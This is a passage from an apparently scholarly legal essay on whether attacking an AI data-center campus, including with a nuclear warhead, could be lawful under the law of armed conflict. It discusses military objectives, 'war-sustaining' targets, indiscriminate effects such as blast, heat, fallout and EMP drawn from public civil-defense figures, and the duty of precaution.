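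Dinstein is stricter about evidence. If a government openly plans to turn a luxury liner into a troopship when it mobilizes, the enemy may attack the empty liner at the outbreak of war. But if field intelligence indicates that an army intends to store munitions in a school, the enemy may not attack the school until the munitions arrive. Dinstein cites as a warning the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy, which the Allies bombed in 1944 on the assumption that no army would pass up such a good observation post, although the Germans had not been using it. He concludes that purpose depends on intentions known to guide the enemy, not on worst-case assumptions.

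The Pentagon's manual sets a looser standard than Dinstein's. According to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026), by the human rights lawyer Mark Lattimer, the manual refers to an object's "intended or possible use in the future". Almost any computer has a possible military use, so that phrase alone would cover every AI data center, but the manual also requires a definite military advantage. Just Security's near-certainty standard is much closer to Dinstein's.

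The stricter approach fits the definition better. An official announcement that a particular model will go to B's cyber forces would resemble the plan for the liner, while a spy's report that some generals would like to have the model is closer to the report about the school.

### Why past training is not enough

A data center that once trained a military model is no longer a military objective if it has no current or planned military use. The same goes for an arms factory that has switched to making refrigerators, even if the army is still firing shells the factory made. Just Security's analysis requires a current or planned use because an attacker must gain a military advantage from destroying the site in the circumstances at the time. Past training doesn't provide that advantage, since the army already has the model and can run it elsewhere.

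Armed forces reportedly used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to speed up American airstrikes on Iran in 2026. Anthropic had built the model partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana. When The Intercept asked whether this made the Indiana site equivalent to a bomb factory, Kalpouzos said it depended on what the site was being used for when the bomb hit.

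A training site can lose its military importance the day the run ends, unless the army keeps returning to it. An army has to keep buying shells because it uses them up, but it can copy a trained model as often as it likes. It might still need to retrain the model, as State B's air force might whenever State A changed its vehicles or camouflage. If the air force had booked the same hall for that work, State A could rely on the planned retraining to argue that the hall still had a military role.

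Early in a training run, A may lack evidence that B's army will use the model. By the time the army has adopted it, destroying the machines that trained it may no longer achieve anything. Training therefore makes a site a lawful target only if A has convincing evidence of a military use while the site still has relevant work to do.

### A company's run with no military customer

Many people who discuss stopping a rival's AI project have a different case in mind, in which a company in State B is training a general-purpose model to sell to the public. The company has no military customer, but State A fears that the finished model will give B a decisive advantage. The campus has no military use, and A knows of no plan to give it one.

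State A could argue that the difference between civilian and military AI is too small to rely on. Dinstein makes a similar point about industry in wartime. A tractor plant can switch to making tanks, a toy factory can switch to precision munitions, and nearly any computer hardware or software can become central to the war effort. He therefore objects to automatically ruling out any industrial plant as a target. A model might change roles faster than a tractor plant, because the company would not have to replace its machinery. A could also argue that if it may bomb a weapons laboratory before the laboratory has produced a weapon, it should not have to wait until a model is trained, since the model could turn out to be more dangerous.

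Recent military use of commercial models gives this argument some force. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), American forces reportedly used AI-enabled systems to help identify, locate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The article also describes how AI companies have loosened their limits on military work. OpenAI deleted a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept some narrower prohibitions. Meta began giving defense agencies access to its Llama models later that year, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on AI for weapons. State A therefore has limited reason to rely on a company's promise to stay out of military work.

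But the ease of moving from civilian to military use does not show that a particular company will do so. Anthropic's partnership to sell AI to defense customers became public in November 2024, and the company announced work with the Defense Department in July 2025, as Buzatu's sources record. By the time the war began in February 2026, an enemy watching the company would have had evidence of military plans for its models for more than a year, although not for each data center that trained them.

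Armies can also lose access to commercial AI. In October 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from its cloud services. Anthropic and the Trump administration came into conflict in early 2026, and the government classified the company as a "supply chain risk". According to Just Security's analysis, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months. These disputes suggest that a government cannot always rely on access to a private model, but may keep using one after its relationship with the company breaks down.

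The comparison with a weapons laboratory is weaker for a general-purpose model than for one that an air force has ordered. The laboratory's staff are already trying to make a weapon, though they may not succeed. The company may succeed completely and still produce a model that only writes software and answers medical questions. Someone would have to decide to use the model for military purposes before it served B's army. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Just Security quotes, rules out attacks that offer "only potential or indeterminate advantages". On the facts State A has, destroying this campus offers only that kind of advantage.

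A serious objection to making A wait is that it may be unable to respond in time if B's army adopts the model overnight. But the same objection applies to any industry that an enemy might convert to military use, and Dinstein does not treat the mere possibility of conversion as enough. A could attack the computers that ran the model for B's army once that use began, or earlier if it had convincing evidence of which computers the army would use. A law requiring the company to give the finished model to B's forces would provide some of that evidence, as would a government takeover of the project with a stated military aim.

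### The American view on "war-sustaining" objects

State A could argue that B's AI industry pays for B's war, rather than rely on what the model may do. This argument depends on the American view that states may attack "war-sustaining" objects.

The Pentagon's manual gives two examples, as Just Security explains. Union forces destroyed Confederate cotton in the American Civil War because cotton sales paid for the South's military operations, and a US-led coalition destroyed narcotics in Afghanistan to weaken Taliban and al-Qaeda finances. The United States later bombed oil refineries and tankers that earned money for the Islamic State. Jennifer O'Connor, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2016 that oil was the main support for the group's fighting, that the revenue went directly to its fighters, and that the group could not easily replace it.

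O'Connor also set limits, noting that each extra link between an object and military action makes the advantage from destroying it less certain. The American legal scholar Ryan Goodman concludes from past practice that a source of revenue must be "regular, indispensable, and principal" in directly maintaining military action.

State B's campus would probably fail that test. The company pays taxes into a budget that many other businesses fund, and B could replace the lost revenue by borrowing or taxing others. A country that financed its army mainly from AI exports would be a harder case, but neither of the two leading AI powers comes close to doing so.

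Dinstein, one of the many critics of the American view, considers the link between export earnings and military action too remote, and points out that the argument would also cover a country's coffee or banana exports. The main manuals on naval, air, cyber and space warfare mostly take the same position.

Biggerstaff (2026) defends the view in *What's in a Name? Much Ado About "War-Sustaining" Objects*, arguing that critics have misunderstood the United States, which applies the ordinary two-part definition and uses "war-sustaining" only to describe how an economic object relates to military operations. If that is right, the label gives State A no additional permission, and A still has to prove a contribution and a definite advantage. In the Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea*, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg says it is not settled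 whether the approach has become customary law. He reads the silence of many governments as a sign that they accept it, at least in Russia's war against Ukraine. That silence is limited evidence for a general rule, since a government may stay silent because it sympathizes with Ukraine.

Recent American legal opinions have interpreted this idea broadly. The Intercept (2025) reported that an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) relied on a "revenue generating target theory" to justify strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs. Critics replied that earlier strikes on revenue-generating targets had at least taken place in real armed conflicts. A later OLC opinion, on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, asserted that civilians who assist in war-sustaining activities are taking a direct part in hostilities, which would make those civilians themselves targets.

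Just Security finds no support for that claim outside the opinion. During the campaign against the Islamic State, American aircraft dropped leaflets urging tanker drivers to leave their trucks before the attack, which fits the view that the drivers were still civilians. Experts who disagreed about much else agreed that ammunition workers do not lose their protection from direct attack by doing their jobs. By the same reasoning, the engineers on B's campus would remain civilians even while training a military model, though an attack on the machines could lawfully endanger the engineers within the limits of proportionality.

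### Military advantage and "coercive value"

US Strategic Command's lawyers were more cautious about economic targets. In an April 2015 paper, one of those Hayes published, they defined economic infrastructure as facilities whose only contribution to the military is tax revenue. They noted that some Defense Department handbooks treat attacks on such facilities as lawful, but that American and allied experts dispute this.

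According to the 2015 paper, before planning a strike on economic infrastructure, planners need intelligence about who owns the facility, how its loss would affect the economy, and how it is connected to enemy military operations. They also have to establish whether it can be distinguished from other civilian objects, what advantage they expect from the attack, and how much incidental harm it would do. The paper warns against basing the analysis on speculation. If State A knew only that B's campus was profitable and technically impressive, it would not know how the campus was connected to B's military operations.

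An undated briefing by the command's lawyers allows strikes on economic targets only if the targets are linked to the adversary's military operations and striking them would give a definite military advantage that outweighs the expected civilian harm. It distinguishes this advantage, which comes from weakening the enemy's forces, from "coercive value", which comes from putting pressure on its government. The briefing does not reject the war-sustaining idea, however, since it says that sites on the command's no-strike list may lose protection if they contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining capability".

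Destroying B's fuel depots would stop its tanks regardless of what its president thought. The loss of B's best-known company might pressure the president into negotiating, but that is not a military advantage, because every tank would still work. Dinstein likewise does not count a change in an enemy's attitude to negotiations as a military advantage.

The main contrary authority is the Hirgigo award, which counted pressure to end the war. The majority reasoned that military action always aims to influence an adversary's political will. This is true of war as a whole, but it is a poor test for choosing targets. If pressure counted, an object would become a better target the more civilians depended on it, and the hospitals' use of B's campus would give A more reason to bomb it. Even the majority referred to economic losses from attacks on "military objectives", and it had already found that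 Hirgigo was going to contribute to military action. Its reasoning therefore does not support an attack on a campus that makes no such contribution.

### A strike meant to frighten a government

State A might attack one of State B's AI campuses mainly to convince B's leaders to shut down the others. We can test such a demonstrative strike by asking what military advantage it would bring without the fear it is meant to cause. If B's artillery depends on the campus, the strike still brings a military advantage, and A's motive does not change the target's status. If the campus is training a commercial model with no known future military use, the strike only delays a civilian project and is unlawful.

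Many real cases would fall between these. State A might choose a campus that does a little military work because the whole country would see its destruction. A could count only the loss of that military work as its advantage, no matter how much the strike was likely to impress B's leaders.

A threat against an entire industry raises the same problem on a larger scale. In 2026 the United States made extensive threats to attack Iran's power plants and bridges, and on April 2 it destroyed a bridge at Karaj. According to the Lieber Institute, former senior American military lawyers argued that individual parts of this infrastructure might be military objectives, but that attacking all of it would be clearly illegal. State A would face the same objection if it threatened to destroy B's AI campuses one after another until B gave up.

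Article 51 of Additional Protocol I separately prohibits violence, and threats of violence, whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The rule also binds states outside the Protocol as customary law. It does not cover every attack that frightens people, since nearly all bombing does that. A strike on a remote military campus would probably not violate the rule even if A hoped to shock B's cabinet, because trying to scare a few ministers is different from trying to terrorize a population. The rule would apply if A planned to make the people of B so afraid of another explosion that they forced their government to stop.

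A genuine military target nearby would not necessarily clear State A of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court has held that an attack can be a crime against civilians even if it has other aims and attacking civilians is not the main one. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, of spreading terror among civilians and of attacking them. It also accepted that certain apparently disproportionate attacks can support an inference that civilians were the actual target, as the Lieber Institute explains. If A used a nuclear warhead within sight of a town when conventional missiles would have disabled the campus, prosecutors could use that choice as evidence of A's intent.

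## Can a nuclear explosion's effects be limited to the target?

State A can aim a warhead at the campus but cannot confine the explosion's effects to it. How far the effects spread depends on the weather, the height of the explosion and its yield (the energy it releases, measured in tons of TNT). In the invented example, a small explosion well above the ground would do most of its damage short of the town. A large one would damage the town directly, and one at ground level could spread radioactive dust over it. On those facts, the strike would probably be indiscriminate, even if every building on the campus were a military objective.

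### The rule on indiscriminate attacks

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I describes three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not aimed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and those using a weapon whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". In every case, the attack must also be of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction.

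A campus is a large, fixed target, so State A should have little trouble showing that it can aim at one. The dispute is about the weapon's effects. The Protocol accepts that lawful attacks may harm civilians nearby, so an effect that reaches beyond the campus does not by itself make an attack indiscriminate. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, a chapter in the same Cambridge book of numbered rules as the chapter on resorting to force, frames the question as whether the attacker can reasonably limit the effects to the vicinity of a lawful target. The meaning of "vicinity" is open to argument when a weapon can break windows several kilometers away.

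Whether the effects can be limited matters because no military advantage can excuse an indiscriminate attack. Under the proportionality rule, however, State A could argue that the campus was valuable enough to justify some civilian deaths.

Some nuclear-armed states may say that the parts of Article 51(4) about weapons do not bind them. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* explains that those parts were arguably new in 1977, and that several NATO members excluded nuclear weapons from the Protocol's new rules. The chapter still concludes that a nuclear attack with uncontrollable effects would be unlawful, because the general ban on indiscriminate attacks is customary law and covers every weapon. The International Court of Justice also stated part of the rule as customary law in 1996, saying that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets".

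If State A wanted both to destroy the campus and to kill or injure the townspeople with fallout, the strike would be a direct attack on civilians, because the townspeople would themselves be an object of the attack.

### What states told the Court

The United Kingdom gave the International Court of Justice the best-known argument that a nuclear strike can be discriminate. It said nuclear weapons might be used in many circumstances, with very different numbers of civilian casualties. Its examples were a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area.

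Opponents replied that every nuclear weapon is indiscriminate because nobody can confine its blast, heat and radiation to lawful targets, either in space or in time. In their view, the weapons are therefore illegal in all circumstances, even without a treaty that bans them.

The Court seemed to agree in paragraph 35 of its Opinion, where it wrote that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time". If that is true of every nuclear explosion, no nuclear strike could satisfy Article 51(4). But the Court did not go that far. It said in paragraph 95 that using such weapons "seems scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but that it lacked sufficient grounds to conclude with certainty that every use would be unlawful.

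The Court did not endorse the British argument either. It observed in paragraph 94 that no state defending limited use had specified the precise circumstances that would justify it, or shown that such use would not escalate into an all-out exchange of high-yield weapons. The demand for precise circumstances is fair. The escalation point fits Article 51(4) less well, because that rule concerns the effects of the attacker's own weapon, and retaliation would be a separate decision by State B.

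The British examples are also a poor match for a data center. A warship at sea has no town nearby and serves no civilian customers. The closest equivalent would be a data center in a desert that serves only an army.

### How far the blast reaches

Published civil-defense figures allow a rough comparison of particular yields and distances, which the Court did not make. The main source is *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2021), which FEMA, the US disaster agency, wrote for emergency planners. The yields used below, 5 and 100 kilotons, are illustrative. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, roughly what the accidental explosion in Beirut's port released in 2020.

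Blast is a wave of high pressure that spreads out from the fireball and weakens with distance. Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), a standard American reference, gives the rule for comparing explosions of different sizes. The distance at which the blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield:

*d* = *d*₁ × *W*^(1/3)

Here *W* is the yield in kilotons, *d*₁ is the distance for a 1-kiloton explosion, and *d* is the distance for a *W*-kiloton explosion. The comparison is exact only if the height of the explosion increases in proportion to the distance. A 100-kiloton explosion has 20 times the energy of a 5-kiloton one, but the same damage reaches only about 2.7 times as far and covers about seven times the area.

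FEMA does not give distances for 5 kilotons. Applying the cube-root rule to its figures for a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level gives these approximate limits:

| Blast damage | 5 kilotons | 100 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: few buildings stand and few people survive | 0.6 km | 1.7 km |
| Moderate: most wood-frame houses are destroyed and serious injuries are common | 1.3 km | 3.5 km |
| Light: most windows break, many with enough force to injure | 3.8 km | 10.4 km |

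FEMA's own figure for the edge of moderate damage from a 100-kiloton explosion is 2¼ miles (3.6 km), very close to the scaled one. The zones have no sharp borders, because hills and buildings deflect the blast. *Nuclear Detonation Effects* (Buddemeier, 2025), a set of training slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, rounds the 10-kiloton distances up slightly, which would extend the light damage zone of a 5-kiloton explosion to about 4 km.

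The town begins 3 km from the campus. If the explosion is also 3 km from the town, a 5-kiloton blast would break windows in the nearest streets and injure some people with flying glass, but most houses would stand. At 100 kilotons, wood-frame houses would collapse in the nearest half-kilometer of the town, and flying glass would endanger people throughout the rest.

### Heat and the first minute of radiation

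The fireball also gives off intense heat, which burns exposed skin and starts fires in its line of sight. Buddemeier puts the range for burns at about a mile (1.6 km) for 10 kilotons, so burns from a 5-kiloton explosion should not reach the town. As yield increases, the range of heat grows faster than that of blast. At 100 kilotons, burns could extend into the zone of light blast damage, which includes the edge of the town. Fires can then spread on their own, and planners don't understand them well in modern cities.

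The flash affects people much farther away than the burns do. According to FEMA, it can temporarily blind people more than 10 miles (16 km) away in daylight, and farther at night. Drivers throughout the town might crash as a result.

A nuclear explosion also emits a burst of radiation within the first minute. FEMA expects few casualties from it beyond about a mile, and its range grows more slowly with yield than the blast's does. The radiation would therefore probably not reach the town at either yield. The 500 people who work on the campus would be most at risk, though the blast would kill many of them anyway.

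### Fallout

Fallout, the radioactive material that settles back to earth after the explosion, is the effect State A would find hardest to limit. The amount depends largely on the height of the explosion. An explosion at or near the ground digs a crater and carries some of the soil into the air. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, an explosion at a height greater than the radius of its fireball digs no crater and produces negligible immediate fallout.

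By Buddemeier's rule of thumb, a nuclear explosion at ground level lifts 0.8 tons of dirt for each ton of yield, or about 8,000 tons for a 10-kiloton explosion. Radioactive material from the weapon condenses on this dirt, and the heavier grains land within a few hours and can create dangerous radiation for tens of kilometers downwind. In a much larger area, reaching hundreds of kilometers, radiation levels are not immediately dangerous but may still require people to stay indoors or avoid local food.

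The direction of fallout is hard to predict because winds differ with altitude. Buddemeier shows measurements from Turk, an American nuclear test whose fallout spread along three separate paths. A ground-level breeze blowing away from a town would therefore be weak evidence that the town was safe.

Rain makes the effects even harder to contain. On April 25, 1953, the United States exploded a 43-kiloton device on a 300-foot tower in Nevada. According to FEMA, heavy rain 36 hours later created a radioactive hot spot in the northeastern United States. FEMA adds that equally heavy rain over Arizona, New Mexico or Texas within 18 hours of the explosion might have forced local authorities to consider measures to protect people.

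Higher explosions still produce some fallout. Their radioactive particles are microscopic and stay in the atmosphere for days to months. Most of the radioactivity decays before the particles land, but rain can bring some down early. A low-altitude explosion also spreads blast and heat over a larger area than one on the ground, so reducing the town's exposure to fallout increases its exposure to blast and heat.

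The claim that nuclear effects cannot be contained in time is partly right. People exposed to radiation in the first days may develop cancer years later, and a few products of the explosion, such as cesium-137, remain radioactive for decades. But radiation from fallout drops by a factor of ten for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs exploded high above the ground, dangerous radiation levels directly below lasted about one day, and lower but still significant levels lasted about five days.

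### Electromagnetic pulse

The explosion's initial radiation also generates an electromagnetic pulse, a sudden surge that can damage electronics. FEMA says the effect depends little on yield for explosions at altitudes below about 5 km, so a smaller warhead would do little to protect the town's electronics. The pulse can directly damage equipment within a few miles. Power lines can carry the surge farther, destroying unprotected devices plugged into wall sockets up to 9 miles (14 km) away. Power cuts lasting hours or days may extend tens of miles beyond the blast damage.

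This matters more at an AI campus than at most targets, because a site that draws a gigawatt has large power lines running to it, which may be part of the same grid that supplies the town. The town would probably lose electricity even in the mildest case considered here, and the effects on patients and water supplies would count as civilian harm when State A weighed the attack.

### Is a strike on the campus indiscriminate?

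If a 5-kiloton weapon exploded high enough to avoid significant local fallout, the town would suffer broken glass, dazzled drivers and a power cut. Those are real harms, but a conventional attack on a large fuel depot or ammunition store can also cause damage outside the site. It is hard to say that such a strike would hit the campus and the town "without distinction". State A would have a reasonable argument that it had limited the effects enough to satisfy Article 51(4), and the case would depend on precautions and proportionality.

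The argument is much weaker at 100 kilotons. State A would know in advance that the blast would destroy homes in the town and that the heat might burn people outdoors. It could reply that it aimed only at the campus and expected these harms to be incidental. But a blast that flattens houses in a town of 40,000 is hard to describe as limited to the vicinity of the target.

Fallout could make even the smaller explosion unlawful. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* concludes that an attack breaches the rule if the attacker cannot control the fallout and knows that the expected weather will spread it over populated areas severely enough to make the attack indiscriminate. Whether a strike is indiscriminate could therefore depend on the weather that day, so lawyers who approved the target months earlier could not have settled the question.

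All of this assumes the whole campus is a military objective. If the army rents a single hall and the others remain civilian, State A has a much harder case to make. Severe damage from a 5-kiloton explosion at ground level would cover more than a square kilometer. Even at 0.1 kilotons, the lowest yield in FEMA's guidance, moderate damage extends a quarter of a mile (400 meters). Neither explosion could destroy one hall and leave its neighbors standing.

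Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol prohibits an attacker from treating several clearly separate military objectives as one when they stand among a concentration of civilians or civilian objects. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* gives the example of a town with barracks, depots and ammunition factories in different places. If available weapons could hit each one individually, a nuclear attack on the whole town would breach the rule.

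The same reasoning would apply to a campus with two military halls at opposite ends and civilian halls between them, if the civilian halls amounted to a concentration of civilian objects. Among the nuclear-armed states, this provision binds only China, Russia and North Korea, because the others either are not parties to the Protocol or excluded nuclear weapons when they joined. According to the chapter, the general ban leads to nearly the same result for those other states, and nuclear attacks on composite targets, such as a building or cluster of buildings that is only partly military, are likely to be unlawful in most circumstances.

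### Why the ban on poison does not settle the matter

If radiation counted as poison, State A could not lawfully use a nuclear weapon, however well it limited the effects. Those who made this argument before the International Court of Justice relied on three texts. A Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose object is to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The Hague Regulations of 1907 banned "poison or poisoned weapons". The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", a phrase broad enough on its face to include radioactive dust.

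Neither the Regulations nor the Geneva Protocol defines its key terms, so the Court relied on how states had applied them in practice and therefore limited the bans to weapons that mainly poison or asphyxiate.

The physical figures fit that distinction fairly well. At 5 or 100 kilotons, blast does much of the killing, and heat becomes more important as yield rises. Fallout also differs from most poisons because its main danger is radiation from particles on the ground. FEMA reports that inhaling or swallowing it accounts for less than 10% of the dose a person outdoors receives. But the Court's reasoning would be less convincing for a weapon designed mainly to contaminate land, because poisoning would be close to its main purpose.

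### Neutral states

Fallout that crosses a border raises a separate problem because it may reach people in a country that has no part in the war. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land warfare declares neutral territory "inviolable". If State B's army rented servers in a neutral country and State A bombed the data center there, the explosion itself would be on protected territory.

The law is less clear on spillover from a strike inside State B. The International Court of Justice considered Nauru's claim that cross-border damage violates neutrality, and a broader argument that neutrality rules out any weapon whose effects an attacker cannot contain within the warring countries. The opposing view is that neutrality was traditionally meant to keep armies out of neutral territory and protect neutral people and ships from attack, and that fallout is neither an army nor an attack on the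 neutral country.

The Court left this disagreement open. Nauru's view seems stronger when the harm is serious and foreseeable. Suppose a neutral border lies 100 km downwind of the campus. An explosion at ground level could force people across the border to stay indoors and throw away crops. A rule that forbids even a single platoon to cross that border would seem relevant to such harm. The trace particles that circle the globe after any nuclear explosion are a much weaker basis for a claim.

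If Nauru was right, this rule would restrict State A more than proportionality does. The neutral country would not have to show that its losses were excessive compared with the value of the campus, because Nauru's version of the rule does not require balancing the two.

### Damage to the natural environment

Some states told the International Court of Justice that nuclear weapons violate environmental law because their effects are widespread and cross borders. The Court agreed that using them could be catastrophic for the environment, and that the health of people, including "generations unborn", depends on the environment. But it did not think states had meant environmental treaties to impose total restraint in war or to remove their right of self-defense. States must still take the environment into account when they judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

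Where Articles 35 and 55 of Additional Protocol I bind a nuclear-armed state, they prohibit only damage that is widespread, long-term and severe all at once. The official commentary, quoted in *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, records that some negotiators measured "long-term" in decades and mentioned 20 or 30 years as a minimum. Others thought that the destruction of French battlefields in the First World War would not have qualified.

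That is a high threshold for a single explosion. Fallout from a ground-level strike on the campus could be widespread and, close to the site, severe. It is uncertain whether the fallout would last long enough, because most of the radioactivity fades within days or weeks, though a small part persists for decades. Contamination that kept farmland out of use for a generation would probably meet the test, but a 5-kiloton explosion high above the ground probably would not. State A would be more likely to breach the rule if it planned to destroy many campuses this way.

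Every state has weaker duties under customary law, whatever treaties it has signed. According to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, the natural environment is a civilian object except where part of it becomes a military objective, and an attacker must take constant care to spare it. Customary law also prohibits wanton destruction, meaning deliberate damage with no military justification. A strike on a military objective would rarely meet that definition, but State A would still have to include the expected damage to forests, rivers and soil when it weighed the civilian harm.

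Part of that damage would come from the data center itself. CEOBS warns that the pollution from attacks on these sites is poorly understood, and that coverage of this year's strikes has focused on lost services. State A would therefore have little evidence for estimating this pollution, even before it considered the warhead's effects.

### A nuclear power station beside the campus

The spread of effects would be most dangerous if a nearby reactor powered the campus. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, and on other military objectives near them. State A therefore could not avoid these restrictions by aiming at the servers instead of the reactor.

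A station loses its protection if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. A nearby objective can lose its protection on similar grounds. If B's army used 30% of the campus to select targets every day, the campus might well be giving support of that kind. The reactor's role would be less direct, because most of its electricity would serve civilian customers. State A would still have to prove that nothing short of an attack would end the support, which would be difficult when the campus depends on cables and cooling equipment outside the reactor.

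Lasley (2025), in *Commingled Nuclear and Cyber Facilities*, takes a more permissive view of cyberattacks on nuclear sites that share a computer network with a facility developing cyberweapons. He argues that a state that mixes the two loses the nuclear site's special protection, either because the site's use has made it a military objective or because the state is using it as a shield. He compares this to Iraq reportedly parking two fighter jets beside the ancient temple at Ur during the Gulf War.

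The argument has two weaknesses. Under Article 56, the protection continues even if the station is a military objective, so becoming one cannot be enough to remove it. An attacker also keeps its duties toward civilians whose own state has endangered them. State B may breach the Protocol by putting a military computing site next to a reactor, since Article 56(5) requires states to try to avoid this, but the people downwind did not choose the location. Lasley also has in mind an attack through a network, which might do little physical damage, whereas the damage from a nuclear warhead would be much harder to limit.

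*The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* argues that even states that reject Article 56 as customary law have to take particular care around reactors. The chapter notes that a nuclear attack on a power station would release the dangerous forces of both the warhead and the reactor, and concludes that such an attack would be unlawful in virtually all imaginable circumstances. This conclusion relies on the general ban on indiscriminate attacks, which every nuclear-armed state accepts.

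A strike on the campus could have the same result without damaging the reactor building. Reactors need electricity to cool their fuel even after they shut down. The blast and electromagnetic pulse could cut the outside supply and damage the backup equipment, while fallout from a ground-level explosion kept repair crews away. State A would have to consider that sequence before the attack, and could not judge whether the reactor was safe from blast-damage distances alone.

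## Must an attacker use non-nuclear means when they would suffice?

State A would usually have to use conventional weapons if they would suffice. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to minimize civilian harm when choosing among the weapons it can feasibly use, and near a town of 40,000 people a conventional warhead would almost always do less harm than a nuclear one. State A could argue that its conventional weapons were too unreliable or too slow, or that B's air defenses would stop them. That argument is difficult to make after the 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Small drones hit the centers, and six months later the company said it could not restore what two of them had held.

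### The attacker's duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* quotes, begins by requiring armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects whenever they conduct military operations. Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for Britain's Royal Air Force, writes in *Law, Targeting and Nuclear Operations* (2019) that every state owes this general duty in nuclear operations.

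State A must do everything feasible to verify that the campus is a military objective and has no special protection, which it might have if B's army used it only for medical work. Software can move military jobs to another data center within hours, so A would have to check again shortly before launching.

A must also take all feasible precautions in choosing its weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. The choice between nuclear and conventional weapons mainly depends on this duty. If A did use a nuclear weapon, the duty would also apply to the yield, timing and height of the explosion.

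The disagreement over whether an attacker must count harm to the civilian parts of a shared building also affects this duty. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must. According to Just Security, the attacker would then have to cut off the army's access through a cyber operation, or damage only the part of the building with military servers, if either is feasible. On the American and Israeli view, A need not count harm to those parts but must still consider the workers and the town, which is enough to favor conventional weapons.

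When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that would endanger civilians least. If A could slow B's artillery just as much by attacking a remote headquarters that receives the campus's results, it would have to attack the headquarters instead of the campus. Boothby thinks this rule is probably not customary law and notes that the United States rejects it, but the Red Cross's study of customary law lists it as custom.

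An attacker must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. SMEX reports that an Iranian news agency published a list of about 30 sites linked to American technology companies ten days after the first strikes on Amazon. A list of sites alone would hardly count as an effective warning, because workers could not learn from it when to stay away.

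A warning would give B's army time to move its work. If the warning mentioned a nuclear warhead, B might also launch its own weapons first. State A would therefore have a plausible reason to keep a nuclear strike secret, and a weaker reason to keep a conventional one secret. As a result, the town might not be warned if A chose the nuclear weapon.

Finally, A must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the campus is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United Kingdom has said that this duty falls only on people who have the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. A could recall a bomber but not a ballistic missile, so if B's army left the campus while a missile was in flight, A could not stop the strike.

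The dispute over whether the Protocol covers nuclear weapons also affects these duties. Boothby thinks parties that made a nuclear statement, like the United Kingdom, need not take the treaty precautions that reflect the proportionality rule when they use nuclear weapons, while parties that made no such statement must take all the treaty precautions. The United States never joined the Protocol, but Dill and Sagan (2025) report in *Creeds and Contestation* that it has internally accepted the principle of precaution as customary law for all its military operations.

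### What "feasible" means and who judges it

The United Kingdom defines feasible as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker may therefore consider the danger to its aircrews, how many missiles it has left and how likely the attack is to fail. Inconvenience alone does not make a conventional attack infeasible. If A's conventional missiles would be in range in two days and the campus would matter just as much then, A should wait.

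The people who plan and order an attack are the first to judge what is feasible, using the information reasonably available to them. For a nuclear strike, they could include the staff officers who drafted the strike option years earlier and the leader who selects it. A court might later review their judgment, but it would have to consider what they could reasonably have known, not only how the strike turned out.

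The duty applies to the weapons a state already has and does not require it to buy others. A state that had spent its whole budget on nuclear missiles could therefore truthfully say that it had no conventional alternative. It would still have to obey the rules on indiscriminate attacks and proportionality, but its own neglect of conventional weapons would have made the duty of precaution easier to satisfy.

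### The argument for putting conventional weapons first

In *The Nuclear Necessity Principle* (2016), Lewis, an arms control researcher, and Sagan, a political scientist, want the United States to turn this flexible duty into a firm rule. The president would promise not to use a nuclear weapon against any target that a conventional weapon could destroy with a reasonable probability of success, even if that meant accepting some risk of failure.

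Lewis and Sagan think the proportionality rule permits too much by itself. If planners believe that a nuclear attack will preserve American society, they can find almost any number of foreign deaths acceptable. A government convinced that B's AI threatened its survival might reason in the same way. The necessity principle is harder to evade because it depends on whether another weapon would work, however important the target is. Lewis and Sagan also treat the choice of weapon as a test of intent, since an attacker that uses a nuclear weapon unnecessarily may want to terrorize civilians.

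Lewis and Sagan offer their principle as a policy and cite two legal authorities for the idea behind it, but neither fully supports the principle. In 1963, in a case brought by survivors, a Tokyo court ruled that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been illegal. It found no military necessity for the indiscriminate bombing of undefended cities, but it did not hold that conventional weapons must always come first. The other authority is the 1996 Opinion, and the passage about necessity that Lewis and Sagan emphasize concerns self-defense, not targeting.

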